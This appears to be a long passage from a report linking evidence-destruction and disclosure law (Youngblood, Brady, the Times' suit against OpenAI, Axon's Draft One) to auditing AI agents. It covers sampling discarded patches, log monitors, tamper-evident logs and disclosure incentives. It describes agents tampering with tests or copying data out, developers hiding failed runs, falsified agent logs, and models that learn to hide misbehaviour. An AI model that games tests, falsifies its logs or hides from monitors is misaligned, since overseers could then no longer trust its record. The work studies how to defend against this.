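Criminal courts apply an even stricter intent rule to evidence that the police lose. In 1983 a man abducted and molested a ten-year-old boy in Tucson, Arizona. The police collected the boy's clothing but didn't refrigerate it, and by the time anyone tried to test the semen stains, they had deteriorated too far to identify the attacker. The boy picked out Larry Youngblood. Youngblood said the boy was mistaken, but a jury convicted him.

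In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld Youngblood's conviction, holding that losing evidence that might have been useful to the accused violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. The majority didn't want to require the police to keep everything of conceivable significance, and noted that courts would otherwise have to guess what the lost material might have shown. In 2000, a newer DNA test on a surviving swab proved Youngblood innocent. The DNA later led the police to another man, who was convicted of the crime.

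The law treats careless destruction of evidence more leniently than careless nondisclosure. A prosecutor who forgets to disclose a material laboratory report breaks the Brady rule, but a police officer who carelessly ruins the sample before the laboratory can test it has not violated the accused's rights. Topham (2017) points out in *Attenuated Deterrence* that the prosecutor's file comes from the police investigation, so lax rules for the police also limit what the prosecutor can disclose.

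Bad faith is very hard to prove. Bay (2008), in *Old Blood, Bad Blood, and Youngblood*, counted only seven published cases in which a court found bad faith, out of more than 1,500 that cited *Youngblood*. Many of those cases probably cited the decision only in passing, so the true success rate is higher than that ratio, but it must still be low.

A party that loses evidence through carelessness risks little more than having to repair the harm to the other side, if anyone can show what the harm was. A strategic party can do better by setting a short deletion period before any dispute arises. Google deleted one-to-one chats after 24 hours unless employees turned the history on, and it left that choice to them even after lawsuits had begun. In a case brought by the games company Epic, a federal judge in California found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep chats out of the litigation, and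 the jury was free to infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google. In 2024 a judge in Washington sharply criticised much the same practice in the government's case over Google's search engine, but he imposed no penalty because he had found against Google on other evidence.

### How often are prosecutors caught?

Figures on Brady violations include only those that came to light. The National Registry of Exonerations reported in *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (2020) that officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of the first 2,400 exonerations in its records. Exonerations are the cases in which the system failed worst, so this is weak evidence about ordinary prosecutions, but it suggests that hidden evidence is common in known wrongful convictions.

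Prosecutors are rarely punished for misconduct. The Registry found that they faced discipline in about 4% of the exonerations in which they had committed misconduct. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, cites an earlier study by the Northern California Innocence Project, which called Brady violations "among the most pervasive forms of prosecutorial misconduct". The study counted 707 cases between 1997 and 2009 in which a California court found that a prosecutor had committed misconduct of some kind. The courts treated the misconduct as harmless in 548 of them. Over roughly the same period, the state bar publicly disciplined six prosecutors for their handling of a criminal case.

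Suing doesn't help much either. John Thompson spent 18 years in a Louisiana prison, 14 of them on death row, after prosecutors withheld a laboratory report showing that a robber's blood type was not his. A jury awarded him $14 million, but in *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) the US Supreme Court overturned the award because he had not shown a pattern of similar violations. Individual prosecutors were already immune from suits over their conduct of a trial. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court had ruled against a prosecutor who said his office had punished him for reporting a doubtful search warrant. *Democracy and Criminal Discovery Reform After Connick and Garcetti* treats the two decisions together as a sign that the courts enforce the Brady rule weakly, because an office faces little liability for hiding evidence and an employee who objects has little protection.

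One prosecutor, Ken Anderson of Texas, did go to jail. Michael Morton spent nearly 25 years in prison after being convicted of killing his wife. Anderson had withheld a transcript in which the grandmother of Morton's three-year-old son said the boy had seen a stranger commit the murder. In 2013 Anderson received a ten-day sentence for contempt of court because he had told the trial judge that he had no such evidence. The judge had asked him directly, so he could be punished for the lie as well as for withholding the transcript. Congress has since required federal judges to remind prosecutors of the Brady rule in a written order at the start of every criminal case, so a prosecutor who breaks the rule also disobeys the court.

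### Opening the whole file

Texas responded to Morton's case with a law that gives the accused most of what the prosecution has. Under open-file discovery, prosecutors share their whole file, apart from work product and some protected information, and don't decide which items are material. North Carolina had introduced such a law in 2004. But Basilio (2024) notes in *A Long Way from Brady* that in many places prosecutors' duties still go little further than the constitutional minimum, even though digital files have made it much easier to share more.

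The argument for opening the prosecution's file is strongest before trial. *Open-File Discovery* (2020) reports that juries decide fewer than 3% of American criminal cases and argues that defendants who have seen the file can make better decisions about pleading guilty. The Brady rule is poorly suited to those decisions because it depends on what a court would have done with the evidence, and most cases never reach trial.

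*The Fragile Promise of Open-File Discovery* (Grunwald, 2017), the best-known test of whether open files work, found little evidence that reforms in North Carolina and Texas affected charging, plea bargaining or sentencing. Grunwald suggests this may be because defence lawyers with hundreds of clients and low fees lack time to read the file, and because police officers write less down when they know the defence will see it.

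Averages like these could easily miss a benefit to a few people. If one file in 200 contained a document that freed an innocent defendant, the average sentence would hardly change, but the reform would still be worthwhile. Grunwald's result is better evidence against the hope that access alone will change how ordinary cases end. Access helps only if someone has recorded what matters and someone reads the file.

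### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

News publishers in New York have spent nearly three years trying to obtain OpenAI's records. The New York Times sued in December 2023, accusing OpenAI of copying millions of its articles, and other publishers joined the litigation. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record what users typed and what the model answered, to see how often it reproduced their work. They learned that OpenAI was still deleting some of these logs.

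On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary consumer accounts, including deleted chats that would normally be erased within 30 days. It didn't cover the company's products for large businesses and universities. OpenAI objected that the publishers were speculating that they might find something, and that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The privacy objection is serious, because someone who deletes a conversation about an illness has good reason to want it gone, and no lawyer in the case represents them.

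The two sides agreed that OpenAI would no longer have to preserve new logs under the order as of September 26, 2025. Under their *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, reports that the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from the tens of billions in ChatGPT's logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it would find these by matching strings of words, among other methods.

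In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. She reasoned that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles could also matter, since OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on how people generally use ChatGPT. She thought three things protected users well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of personal details, and a court order restricting the publishers' use of the data.

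On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had given their words to the company voluntarily. He also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. The ruling matters for anyone who oversees a company with many records because, if OpenAI had run the search, the publishers would have had to trust its search terms and could not have worked out how common copying was.

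OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the company complied with the ruling. The publishers disagree about how well. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions, in a motion that they filed together as News Plaintiffs (2026). They allege that:

- OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang's order of May 2025, including about 5% of the conversations chosen for the sample, and replaced them with others;
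- it swapped a further 731,402 conversations because of a processing error;
- its first version of the sample, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 1,000 per conversation;
- it told the court that it couldn't search its logs for the publishers' articles, when it had already built tools for searching such data and held 78 million conversations with personal details removed.

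These are one side's accusations, and much of the supporting testimony is blacked out. According to the motion, OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the sample, although the motion's own figures add up to nearer 9%. But some of the criticism comes from the judge, Wang, who called the redacted sample "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable one only a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026), but put off deciding on an earlier request for sanctions.

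OpenAI replied in August that the publishers wanted to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent millions of dollars on discovery. It also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. When the publishers complained in 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased their search results, OpenAI answered that the publishers had requested the change that caused the loss and had saved their work on a temporary drive. A judge deciding what either side intended must sort through many such claims.

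The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying. They cite Rule 37(b), which deals with disobeying orders, and Rule 37(e). Only the adverse inference under Rule 37(e) requires proof of intent to deprive, so Wang's explicit order makes sanctions easier to obtain than if OpenAI had simply followed its usual deletion schedule.

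The deleted conversations seem unlikely to have doubled the number of word-for-word reproductions found. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its expert found 24 in the 20 million conversations. To double that total, the million or so deleted conversations would need to have contained them at about 20 times the average rate, which could happen if people tend to delete chats in which they got round a paywall. The publishers have a better argument about conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web, which they say the replacements left underrepresented. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) notes that the court had not decided the main question of fair use by early November.

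The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Few of the people who might want to see an AI company's discarded records could afford litigation on this scale.

### The first draft of a police report

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells police departments a tool called Draft One. It uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. As originally designed, the tool didn't keep the model's draft, so only the edited version remained once the officer had copied the text into the department's own system and closed the browser tab.

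The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published Axon's explanation in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025). In a discussion of Draft One, an Axon product manager said that drafts disappeared "by design" because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. He presented the lack of extra copies as an advantage for customers.

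Officers who type their own reports don't usually keep every draft either, so Axon wasn't removing an existing record. But a model's draft, unlike an officer's rough notes, can help show whether a statement came from the software or the officer. Suppose the final report states that a suspect reached for his waistband. If the draft contains the same words and nobody on the recording mentions it, the model may have made it up and the officer may have missed it. If the draft leaves it out, the officer added it, perhaps from memory and perhaps to justify using force. Without the draft, nobody can check an officer's claim that the software caused an error in the report.

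The rules that depend on intent would do little about this. An officer who closes a browser tab in the ordinary way is hardly acting in bad faith under *Youngblood*, even if the company designed the tool to leave nothing to disclose.

A California statute, SB 524, has required police agencies since January 1, 2026 to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The official report must state that AI wrote all or part of it and name the program, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are correct. The agency must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. These requirements apply whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit or meant to hide something.

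The law covers only the first draft, so an officer who had the tool write three versions could lawfully discard the second and third. It also doesn't treat the draft as the officer's own statement, so officers don't have to answer for sentences they deleted. Defence lawyers still have to obtain the draft through discovery, but they can see from the notice on the report that one exists.

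## How can overseers check a mass of discarded material?

California's rule about police reports gives a defence lawyer one extra draft to read. An AI developer that kept and disclosed everything would hand over far more. The example of 10,000 programming tasks with eight candidates each left 70,000 discarded patches, 80 of them harmful. At five minutes a patch, one person would need about three years to read them all.

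### Burying the other side

Lawyers call it a document dump when one side hands over a huge number of files without pointing out what matters. It can be a deliberate tactic, and *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech* lists producing reams of irrelevant documents among the tricks lawyers used long before they had machine learning.

Hartline and colleagues explain that American courts have mostly let prosecutors satisfy the Brady rule this way. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the government handed over millions of pages in an awkward format, and an appeals court accepted this because it saw no bad faith. In *United States v. Skilling* (2009), the case against Enron's former chief executive, another appeals court noted that both sides had equal access to the government's enormous file. Prosecutors may not pad a file to hide something in it, and they must supply it in a form the defence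 can search.

A minority of judges want more than disclosure. In *United States v. Salyer* (2010), a federal judge in California wrote that "at some point 'disclosure,' in order to be meaningful, requires 'identification' as well." A New York court later declined to follow that ruling, partly because the defence team in its case wasn't small.

The equal-access argument is weak for AI oversight because a developer knows how its system fails and has the computing power to search the logs, while a regulator may have only a few staff and a programmer may have only a few hours. But if the developer has to identify the important items, the overseer again depends on the developer's judgement. Overseers therefore need ways to check the material without reading all of it or trusting the developer to select what matters.

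### What a random sample can find

The formula for the password test also works for sampling. If 1% of the discards are harmful, a random sample of 300 has only about a 5% chance of containing no harmful ones. An overseer who reads 300 random discards and finds nothing harmful can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the harmful share is three divided by the sample size. The total number of discards hardly matters, so a sample of 300 supports the same conclusion whether there are 70,000 or 70 million.

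Reading a sample of the discarded material takes little effort and is a very good way to find common problems. A developer who falsely described its rejected patches as "mostly formatting errors" could not easily mislead an overseer who had read 300 of them.

Rare problems are much harder to find. The 80 harmful patches make up only 0.11% of the 70,000.

| Discards read | Chance of finding at least one of the 80 | Reading time at five minutes each |
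|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 68% | 83 hours |
| 2,600 | 95% | 217 hours |

Even the largest of these samples would contain only about three harmful patches, and the figures hold only if the reader recognises every one. A reader who recognises half of them needs a sample about twice as large.

The way the overseer draws the sample also matters. Suppose the agent misbehaved in all eight runs on ten tasks, leaving 70 harmful patches among the discards. A sample of 300 patches drawn individually at random has a 26% chance of including at least one. If the overseer instead picks 43 tasks at random and reads all seven discards from each, the workload is almost the same but the chance drops to 4%. Reading task by task is easier, because the reader only has to understand each problem once, but it is a poor way to find misbehaviour concentrated in a few tasks.

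The overseer must also choose which items to check, and must do so after the developer has finalized the list. Otherwise the developer could remove the worst runs before the overseer draws the sample.

### Software that learns what to show next

Lawyers with millions of documents use technology-assisted review, the type of software that can lead prosecutors to miss favourable evidence. A federal court first expressly approved it for civil discovery in 2012. The common version works like this:

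1. A reviewer labels a first batch of documents, chosen at random or by keyword, as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software finds a rule that separates the two groups.
3. It ranks the unread documents by how likely they are to be relevant and shows the reviewer the top batch.
4. The reviewer labels that batch, and the software updates its rule.
5. The reviewer stops when several batches in a row contain nothing relevant.

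This saves a lot of reading when the relevant documents resemble one another. Simulations by Hartline and colleagues show how it can fail when they don't. Each document was a point on a chart, with similar documents close together. One collection had 500 incriminating documents, 100 that favoured the accused and 1,000 that were irrelevant. When the reviewer labelled only the incriminating documents as relevant, the software never reached the favourable ones, because every label steered it towards the incriminating cluster. It found both kinds when the reviewer labelled both as relevant, although it found the favourable ones more slowly.

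In another collection, only 10 documents favoured the accused. The first random batch was unlikely to include any of them, so the software had no example to learn from. It never found them, even though the reviewer would have labelled them as relevant. With a separate search for favourable evidence, the software found all 10 soon after random selection picked the first one.

Two searches also did better when no single straight line could separate both groups from the irrelevant documents. A combined search found all the incriminating documents well before the favourable ones. A reviewer would then have had to either stop and miss most of the favourable evidence, or continue and read a lot of irrelevant material. With two searches, each group could have its own dividing line and stopping point.

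Even a separate search for the favourable documents missed some when they came in several unrelated kinds, unless the reviewer read many irrelevant documents. More flexible software did better, and commercial tools may well be flexible enough to make this problem and the straight-line problem rare. Hartline and colleagues expect the other two problems, one-sided labels and very rare documents, to persist in most uses of this kind of software.

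A safety team should run a separate search for each kind of misbehaviour. If a reviewer labels examples of agents tampering with tests, the search will find more test tampering, but it may miss a patch that copies bank details to an outside server, because the two can look completely different.

### Who trains the software, and who checks it

The party that holds the documents usually also labels them, which gives it some control over what the software finds. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) examines how lawyers could exploit this. According to Hartline and colleagues, the paper describes at least six ways to hide damaging documents while appearing to comply. Guha and colleagues think better safeguards can prevent such abuse, and emphasise better measures of how well a search worked.

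The usual measure is recall, the share of relevant documents that the search found. In the collection with 500 incriminating documents and 10 favourable ones, a search that found all 500 and none of the 10 would have a recall of 98%. An overseer should therefore ask for recall on each kind of misbehaviour separately.

In civil cases, another check is to let the other side read some of the documents that the software or its users marked as irrelevant. Parties sometimes agree to this, but it can be contentious. In litigation over products made by Exactech, the two sides proposed "nearly identical" rules for the software but disagreed about whether the plaintiffs could inspect unprivileged documents that Exactech's reviewers had marked as non-responsive, according to the law firm Sidley (2024).

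### Language models as readers

A language model can read logs without first learning from a reviewer's labels. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested one on records of safe and unsafe agent runs. The model labelled the steps it examined as benign, suspicious or malicious, and the software flagged a run after one malicious or three suspicious verdicts. This method caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. Checking each run took about 47,800 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

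Another version used fewer tokens by applying simple rules to decide which steps the model should examine. At first it caught 37.0% of the unsafe runs. After the researchers used a language model to improve the rules and the instructions together, it caught 72.8%, with 5.9% false alarms, and used 14,600 tokens per run.

If those last rates held for the payroll agent's discards, the software would flag about 58 of the 80 harmful patches and more than 4,100 harmless ones. Only about one in 70 flagged patches would be harmful, but a random sample of 300 of them would have about a 99% chance of including a harmful one, compared with 29% for 300 patches from the whole pile. The overseer should still read some unflagged patches, because the 22 missed ones may share a kind of harm that the software doesn't detect.

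Overseers also think of new questions later. After an incident, a company might want to know whether any agent had emailed an address the user never mentioned, and a model would have to reread every stored log. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise each log once, without knowing the questions, and then answered later questions from the summary alone. For long logs, eight separate checks used 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per log, including the summary, compared with 240,000 when the log was reread for each check. A single check used slightly more tokens with the summary than without it.

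The summaries were at least as good as rereading the full logs in most comparisons. On rules that combined several facts, a small model scored 0.777 with the summaries and 0.706 with the full logs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A larger model scored 0.713 with the full logs. These models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the costs are more informative than the scores. The summaries worked badly for rules about what a message said and for logs with long outputs from computer screens. An overseer who keeps only summaries may lose the evidence needed to answer a later question.

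### Proving that nothing relevant is missing

Sometimes a developer has a good reason not to show irrelevant discards, such as protecting trade secrets or users' private conversations. The regulator then wants proof that the developer has handed over every relevant run, while the developer wants to reveal as little else as possible. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) introduces a procedure for this called the critical points protocol.

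In the simplest case, the developer ranks its runs by a single score for how suspicious they are, and everyone agrees that all the relevant runs rank above all the irrelevant ones. The developer hands over the top three and says that the rest are irrelevant. To check this, the regulator needs to see only the fourth, because if that one is irrelevant, so are all those below it.

With two scores, a line replaces the cut-off. Suppose a regulator asks for every run in which an agent tried to copy data off a server, and software gives each of eight runs two scores from 0 to 10.

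| Run | Files opened outside the task | Data sent out | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| B | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 6 | No |
| D | 6 | 4 | No |
| E | 3 | 3 | No |
| F | 2 | 4 | No |
| G | 4 | 2 | No |
| H | 1 | 1 | No |

The protocol needs a third party that both sides trust.

1. The developer gives all eight runs to the third party and marks A and B as relevant.
2. The third party looks for critical points. An irrelevant run is critical if a straight line could put it on the same side as the relevant runs, with all the other irrelevant runs on the opposite side. C is critical, because a line at 5 for data sent puts A, B and C above it and the rest below. D is critical for the same reason, with a line at 5 for files opened. No such line exists for E, F, G or H, because C and D block the way.
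3. The third party sends A, B, C and D to the regulator, who labels each one.
4. The third party compares the regulator's labels with the developer's. A court settles any disagreement.
5. The third party sends the regulator any other run that could still be relevant, given the agreed labels. Here there are none, so E, F, G and H stay private.

If the developer tries to hide B by marking only A as relevant, B becomes a critical point, so the third party sends it to the regulator along with A and C. The regulator recognises B as relevant, and the court agrees. But the regulator has confirmed only one irrelevant run, C, which isn't enough to rule out any of the others. The third party therefore sends all of them, including the four that the developer could have kept private by marking B as relevant too.

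Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that this works whenever a straight line, or its equivalent with more scores, separates relevant runs from irrelevant ones. The regulator always gets every relevant run. No procedure with that guarantee can reveal fewer irrelevant runs, and lying doesn't let the developer reveal less. The calculations are also fast enough to be practical.

The need for clean separation seriously limits the method. If a ninth run with scores of 2 and 3 were relevant, no line could separate the two groups, and the third party would have to send everything. The method also needs many more runs than numbers per run, and software usually describes a document with hundreds of numbers instead of two. With 700 runs and 768 numbers for each, a dividing surface can nearly always isolate any group of runs, so every irrelevant run becomes critical and nothing stays private. *Error-Tolerant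 E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) presents versions for data without a clean dividing line, designed to deliver almost all the relevant documents instead of all of them.

The protocol also assumes that the developer gives the third party every run. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan consider this easier to enforce than a duty to hand over only relevant runs, because nobody can excuse a missing document by saying that it seemed irrelevant. But if the developer deletes B before the procedure starts, the procedure will run normally on the remaining seven and won't reveal the deletion.

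### Fixing the number of attempts

A developer can make such deletions visible by keeping a tamper-evident log. The log relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of text that changes if anyone alters even one character. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a version in which each entry has a number, its contents and the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 12, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 13, and if someone removes entry 12, the numbers skip from 11 to 13.

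A developer who controls the whole log could still rewrite every entry from 12 onwards and recalculate the hashes. To prevent that, the developer regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a public register. After any later rewrite, the recalculated hash will not match the outsider's copy.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping documents, and a related method now protects the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The technique requires little computing time, storage or money. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a proof about a log of 80 million events takes up 3 kilobytes. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a version for AI agents that took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. They estimate that publishing the hashes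 for 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30.

Their tests also showed why the outside copy matters. Linked hashes alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry links back to it. They also couldn't detect when someone kept two versions of the log to show to different people. The full system caught every change in the tests, with no false alarms.

Suppose the developer in the password example must write a numbered entry before each run begins, and a regulator holds the latest hash. After 27 runs, the developer can't present the one pass as the only attempt. The log also fixes the list of runs, so the regulator can pick entry numbers at random, and the developer must open those entries and no others. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so a developer can open three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest closed. *aiAuthZ*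 lets a company erase the contents of old entries without breaking the chain, so the number of attempts can stay on record even when privacy rules require deletion.

### Entries that nobody wrote

An unbroken chain of hashes proves that nobody has changed the entries, but not that the developer recorded every run. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system doesn't try to guarantee that the record is complete. A developer could run 26 tests on a computer without a log and record only the 27th.

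In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a program that runs an agent and writes its log. They then made the program falsify 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain still passed its check all 28 times. They also examined 16 widely used programs of this kind, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program.

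Logs can have gaps without any bad intent. One popular program, SWE-agent, rejects a reply if the model tries to use several tools at once, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, although each log looked complete.

Careful reading doesn't solve the problem either. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs, one AI reader detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched logs. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched logs. Panels of three people detected 37% of the changes.

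Checking the agent's log against a second record worked far better. Dai and colleagues placed a separate program between the agent's software and the model to copy every message. They also recorded every process that started and every file that changed. They then checked this record and the agent's own log against each other, using rules fixed in advance. This caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The model's supplier also kept its own copies of all 708 exchanges, which matched the second record exactly.

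Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves more generally that one reliable record of a violation is enough to refute a claim such as "a person approved every email". To support the claim, an auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators don't control and that would reveal any email missing from the log. In Zhao's example, the log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail server shows four. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

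A company that uses an agent built on someone else's model can get a second record from the model's supplier. A developer that tests its own model has no outside supplier to turn to, because it writes the agent's software, runs the computers and supplies the model itself. An embedded evaluator could keep the second record if every test had to pass through the evaluator's system. If that isn't practical, the evaluator could compare the developer's log with the computing time the developer used. This check is crude, but 27 runs of a long test use roughly 27 times as much computing time as one run.

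## Would a duty to disclose reduce testing or teach models to hide?

A tamper-evident log can show how many tests a developer ran, but a developer who fears what it might reveal can run fewer. And if a developer trains a model to avoid what overseers object to in its discarded attempts, the model may keep doing those things in ways that are harder to notice.

### A box with no label

In one economic theory, sellers disclose everything without any duty to do so. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller can't get away with lying but is free to say nothing. A seller with 100 apples will say so to get the full price. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 has a reason to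 say so too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, so a sensible buyer treats an unlabelled box as empty.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, call this process unravelling and also credit Paul Milgrom, who published the same result in 1981. If AI oversight worked this way, a regulator who received no score from a hacking test would assume the worst possible score, and any developer with a better one would publish it.

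Unravelling often fails in practice. Dranove and Jin list the assumptions it needs, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. The last assumption failed for many people in an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). People with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't, and many recipients trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Overseers of AI seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a developer left unsaid.

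They may not notice that anything was withheld either. In the password test, a developer who ran 27 tests and reported one pass appears to have disclosed its result. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment, in which picking the best evidence from a larger pool often distorted communication more than withholding evidence did, and some receivers didn't fully allow for this selection.

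### Not testing as a way out

A company may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information. The better-known one is that managers can withhold bad news because investors can't tell them from managers who have no news.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 models would fail a safety test, and that developers have tested a random half of them. The developers of the 40 models that passed publish their results. The developers of the ten that failed publish nothing, so a regulator can't tell those models from the 50 untested ones, ten of which would also fail. The regulator should therefore put the chance that a model with no published result is a failure at one in three (20 of these 60). That is bad, but much better than the certain failure that Grossman's buyers would assume.

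An enforced duty to disclose would expose the ten hidden failures. But the regulator would then know that every silent developer hadn't tested, and the estimated risk for those models would fall from 33% to 20%, making it more attractive not to test. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 how a duty to disclose can discourage testing even when tests cost nothing. Without the duty, sellers can't prove that they have no results, so buyers suspect them of hiding bad ones, and they may as well test and publish. With the duty, buyers believe a seller who claims not to have tested, so the seller can safely skip the test.

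When tests cost money, a duty to disclose also makes some of them not worth running, because a test is worth more to a company that can bury a bad result than to one that must publish it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, since a duty gives consumers all the information companies have but leads companies to gather less.

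Some of the tests that a duty to disclose would discourage are not worth running. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who can keep quiet investigate too much, because they profit from good news and ignore bad news. In that model, requiring sellers to disclose is good for society. Similarly, a developer would save money by no longer rerunning the password test in search of one pass. But Shavell's sellers start out knowing no more than their buyers. Oren Bar-Gill and Ariel Porat show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal when owners know more than buyers about their assets before they investigate, as AI developers usually do.

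### One hundred models and an optional test

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) finds that a regulator can sometimes do better by letting a company test in secret, even if tests are free. The example below is a much simplified version of that model.

Suppose that 8 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a developer can run an optional test with three possible results.

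| Test result | Safe models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72 | 0 |
| Worrying | 20 | 4 |
| Proof of danger | 0 | 4 |

The regulator blocks any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer would withdraw a model only if that chance was above 50%. An untested model has an 8% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator allows it. A worrying test result raises the chance to 17%, so the regulator would block the model even though the developer still wants to sell it.

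If the developer can test in private, it tests all 100 models, withdraws the four that testing proves dangerous and says nothing about the rest. Four of the 96 models it sells are dangerous. A regulator who understands this will allow the sales, since the risk is only about 4%.

Now suppose that the regulator must see every result. Testing would keep all eight dangerous models off the market, but it would also keep off 20 safe ones. This developer considers selling a dangerous model about as bad as losing a safe one, so it prefers not to test, and all eight dangerous models go on sale, twice as many as without the duty to disclose.

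The result depends on how far apart the developer and the regulator are on how much risk to accept. Suppose a more careful developer would withdraw any model with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous. It then considers selling one dangerous model as bad as losing four safe ones. For this developer, stopping eight dangerous models is worth losing 20 safe ones, so it tests even when the regulator will see the results. The duty to disclose helps in this case because, if testing were secret, the developer would sell the four dangerous models that had worrying results.

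Herresthal proves this more generally. If the regulator is initially inclined to allow a product, a duty to disclose helps the regulator when its safety standards are similar to the developer's, and can harm both when their standards are far apart. The regulator can also inspect at random. In the example, the less careful developer is just willing to test if the regulator sees the private results for a randomly chosen one in four models.

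| Rule for the less careful developer | Does it test? | Dangerous models sold | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Disclosure of any test it runs | No | 8 | 0 |
| Random inspection of one in four | Yes | 3 | 5 |
| Compulsory test, with disclosure | Yes | 0 | 20 |

The case for secrecy is limited because it relies on a developer who will withdraw a model after seeing proof of danger. If the developer would sell the model anyway, secret testing achieves nothing. Herresthal's economic model also assumes that a company discloses either all its findings or none, so it doesn't cover a developer who publishes one pass out of 27. If a regulator blocks untested products, the developer has no reason to avoid testing, because it has no sales to lose by testing.

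### Registered drug trials

Drug companies are the closest real comparison. Herresthal notes that they often don't do the follow-up studies that regulators request after approving a drug, or don't release all the findings. Herresthal's model predicts that a compulsory public register of trials would improve decisions about some drugs but discourage useful studies of others.

There is good evidence that registration changes what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when few researchers registered their plans in advance, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when registration had become standard, two did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care also changed over those years, but researchers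 who had named their main outcome in advance could no longer switch to a more favourable one afterwards.

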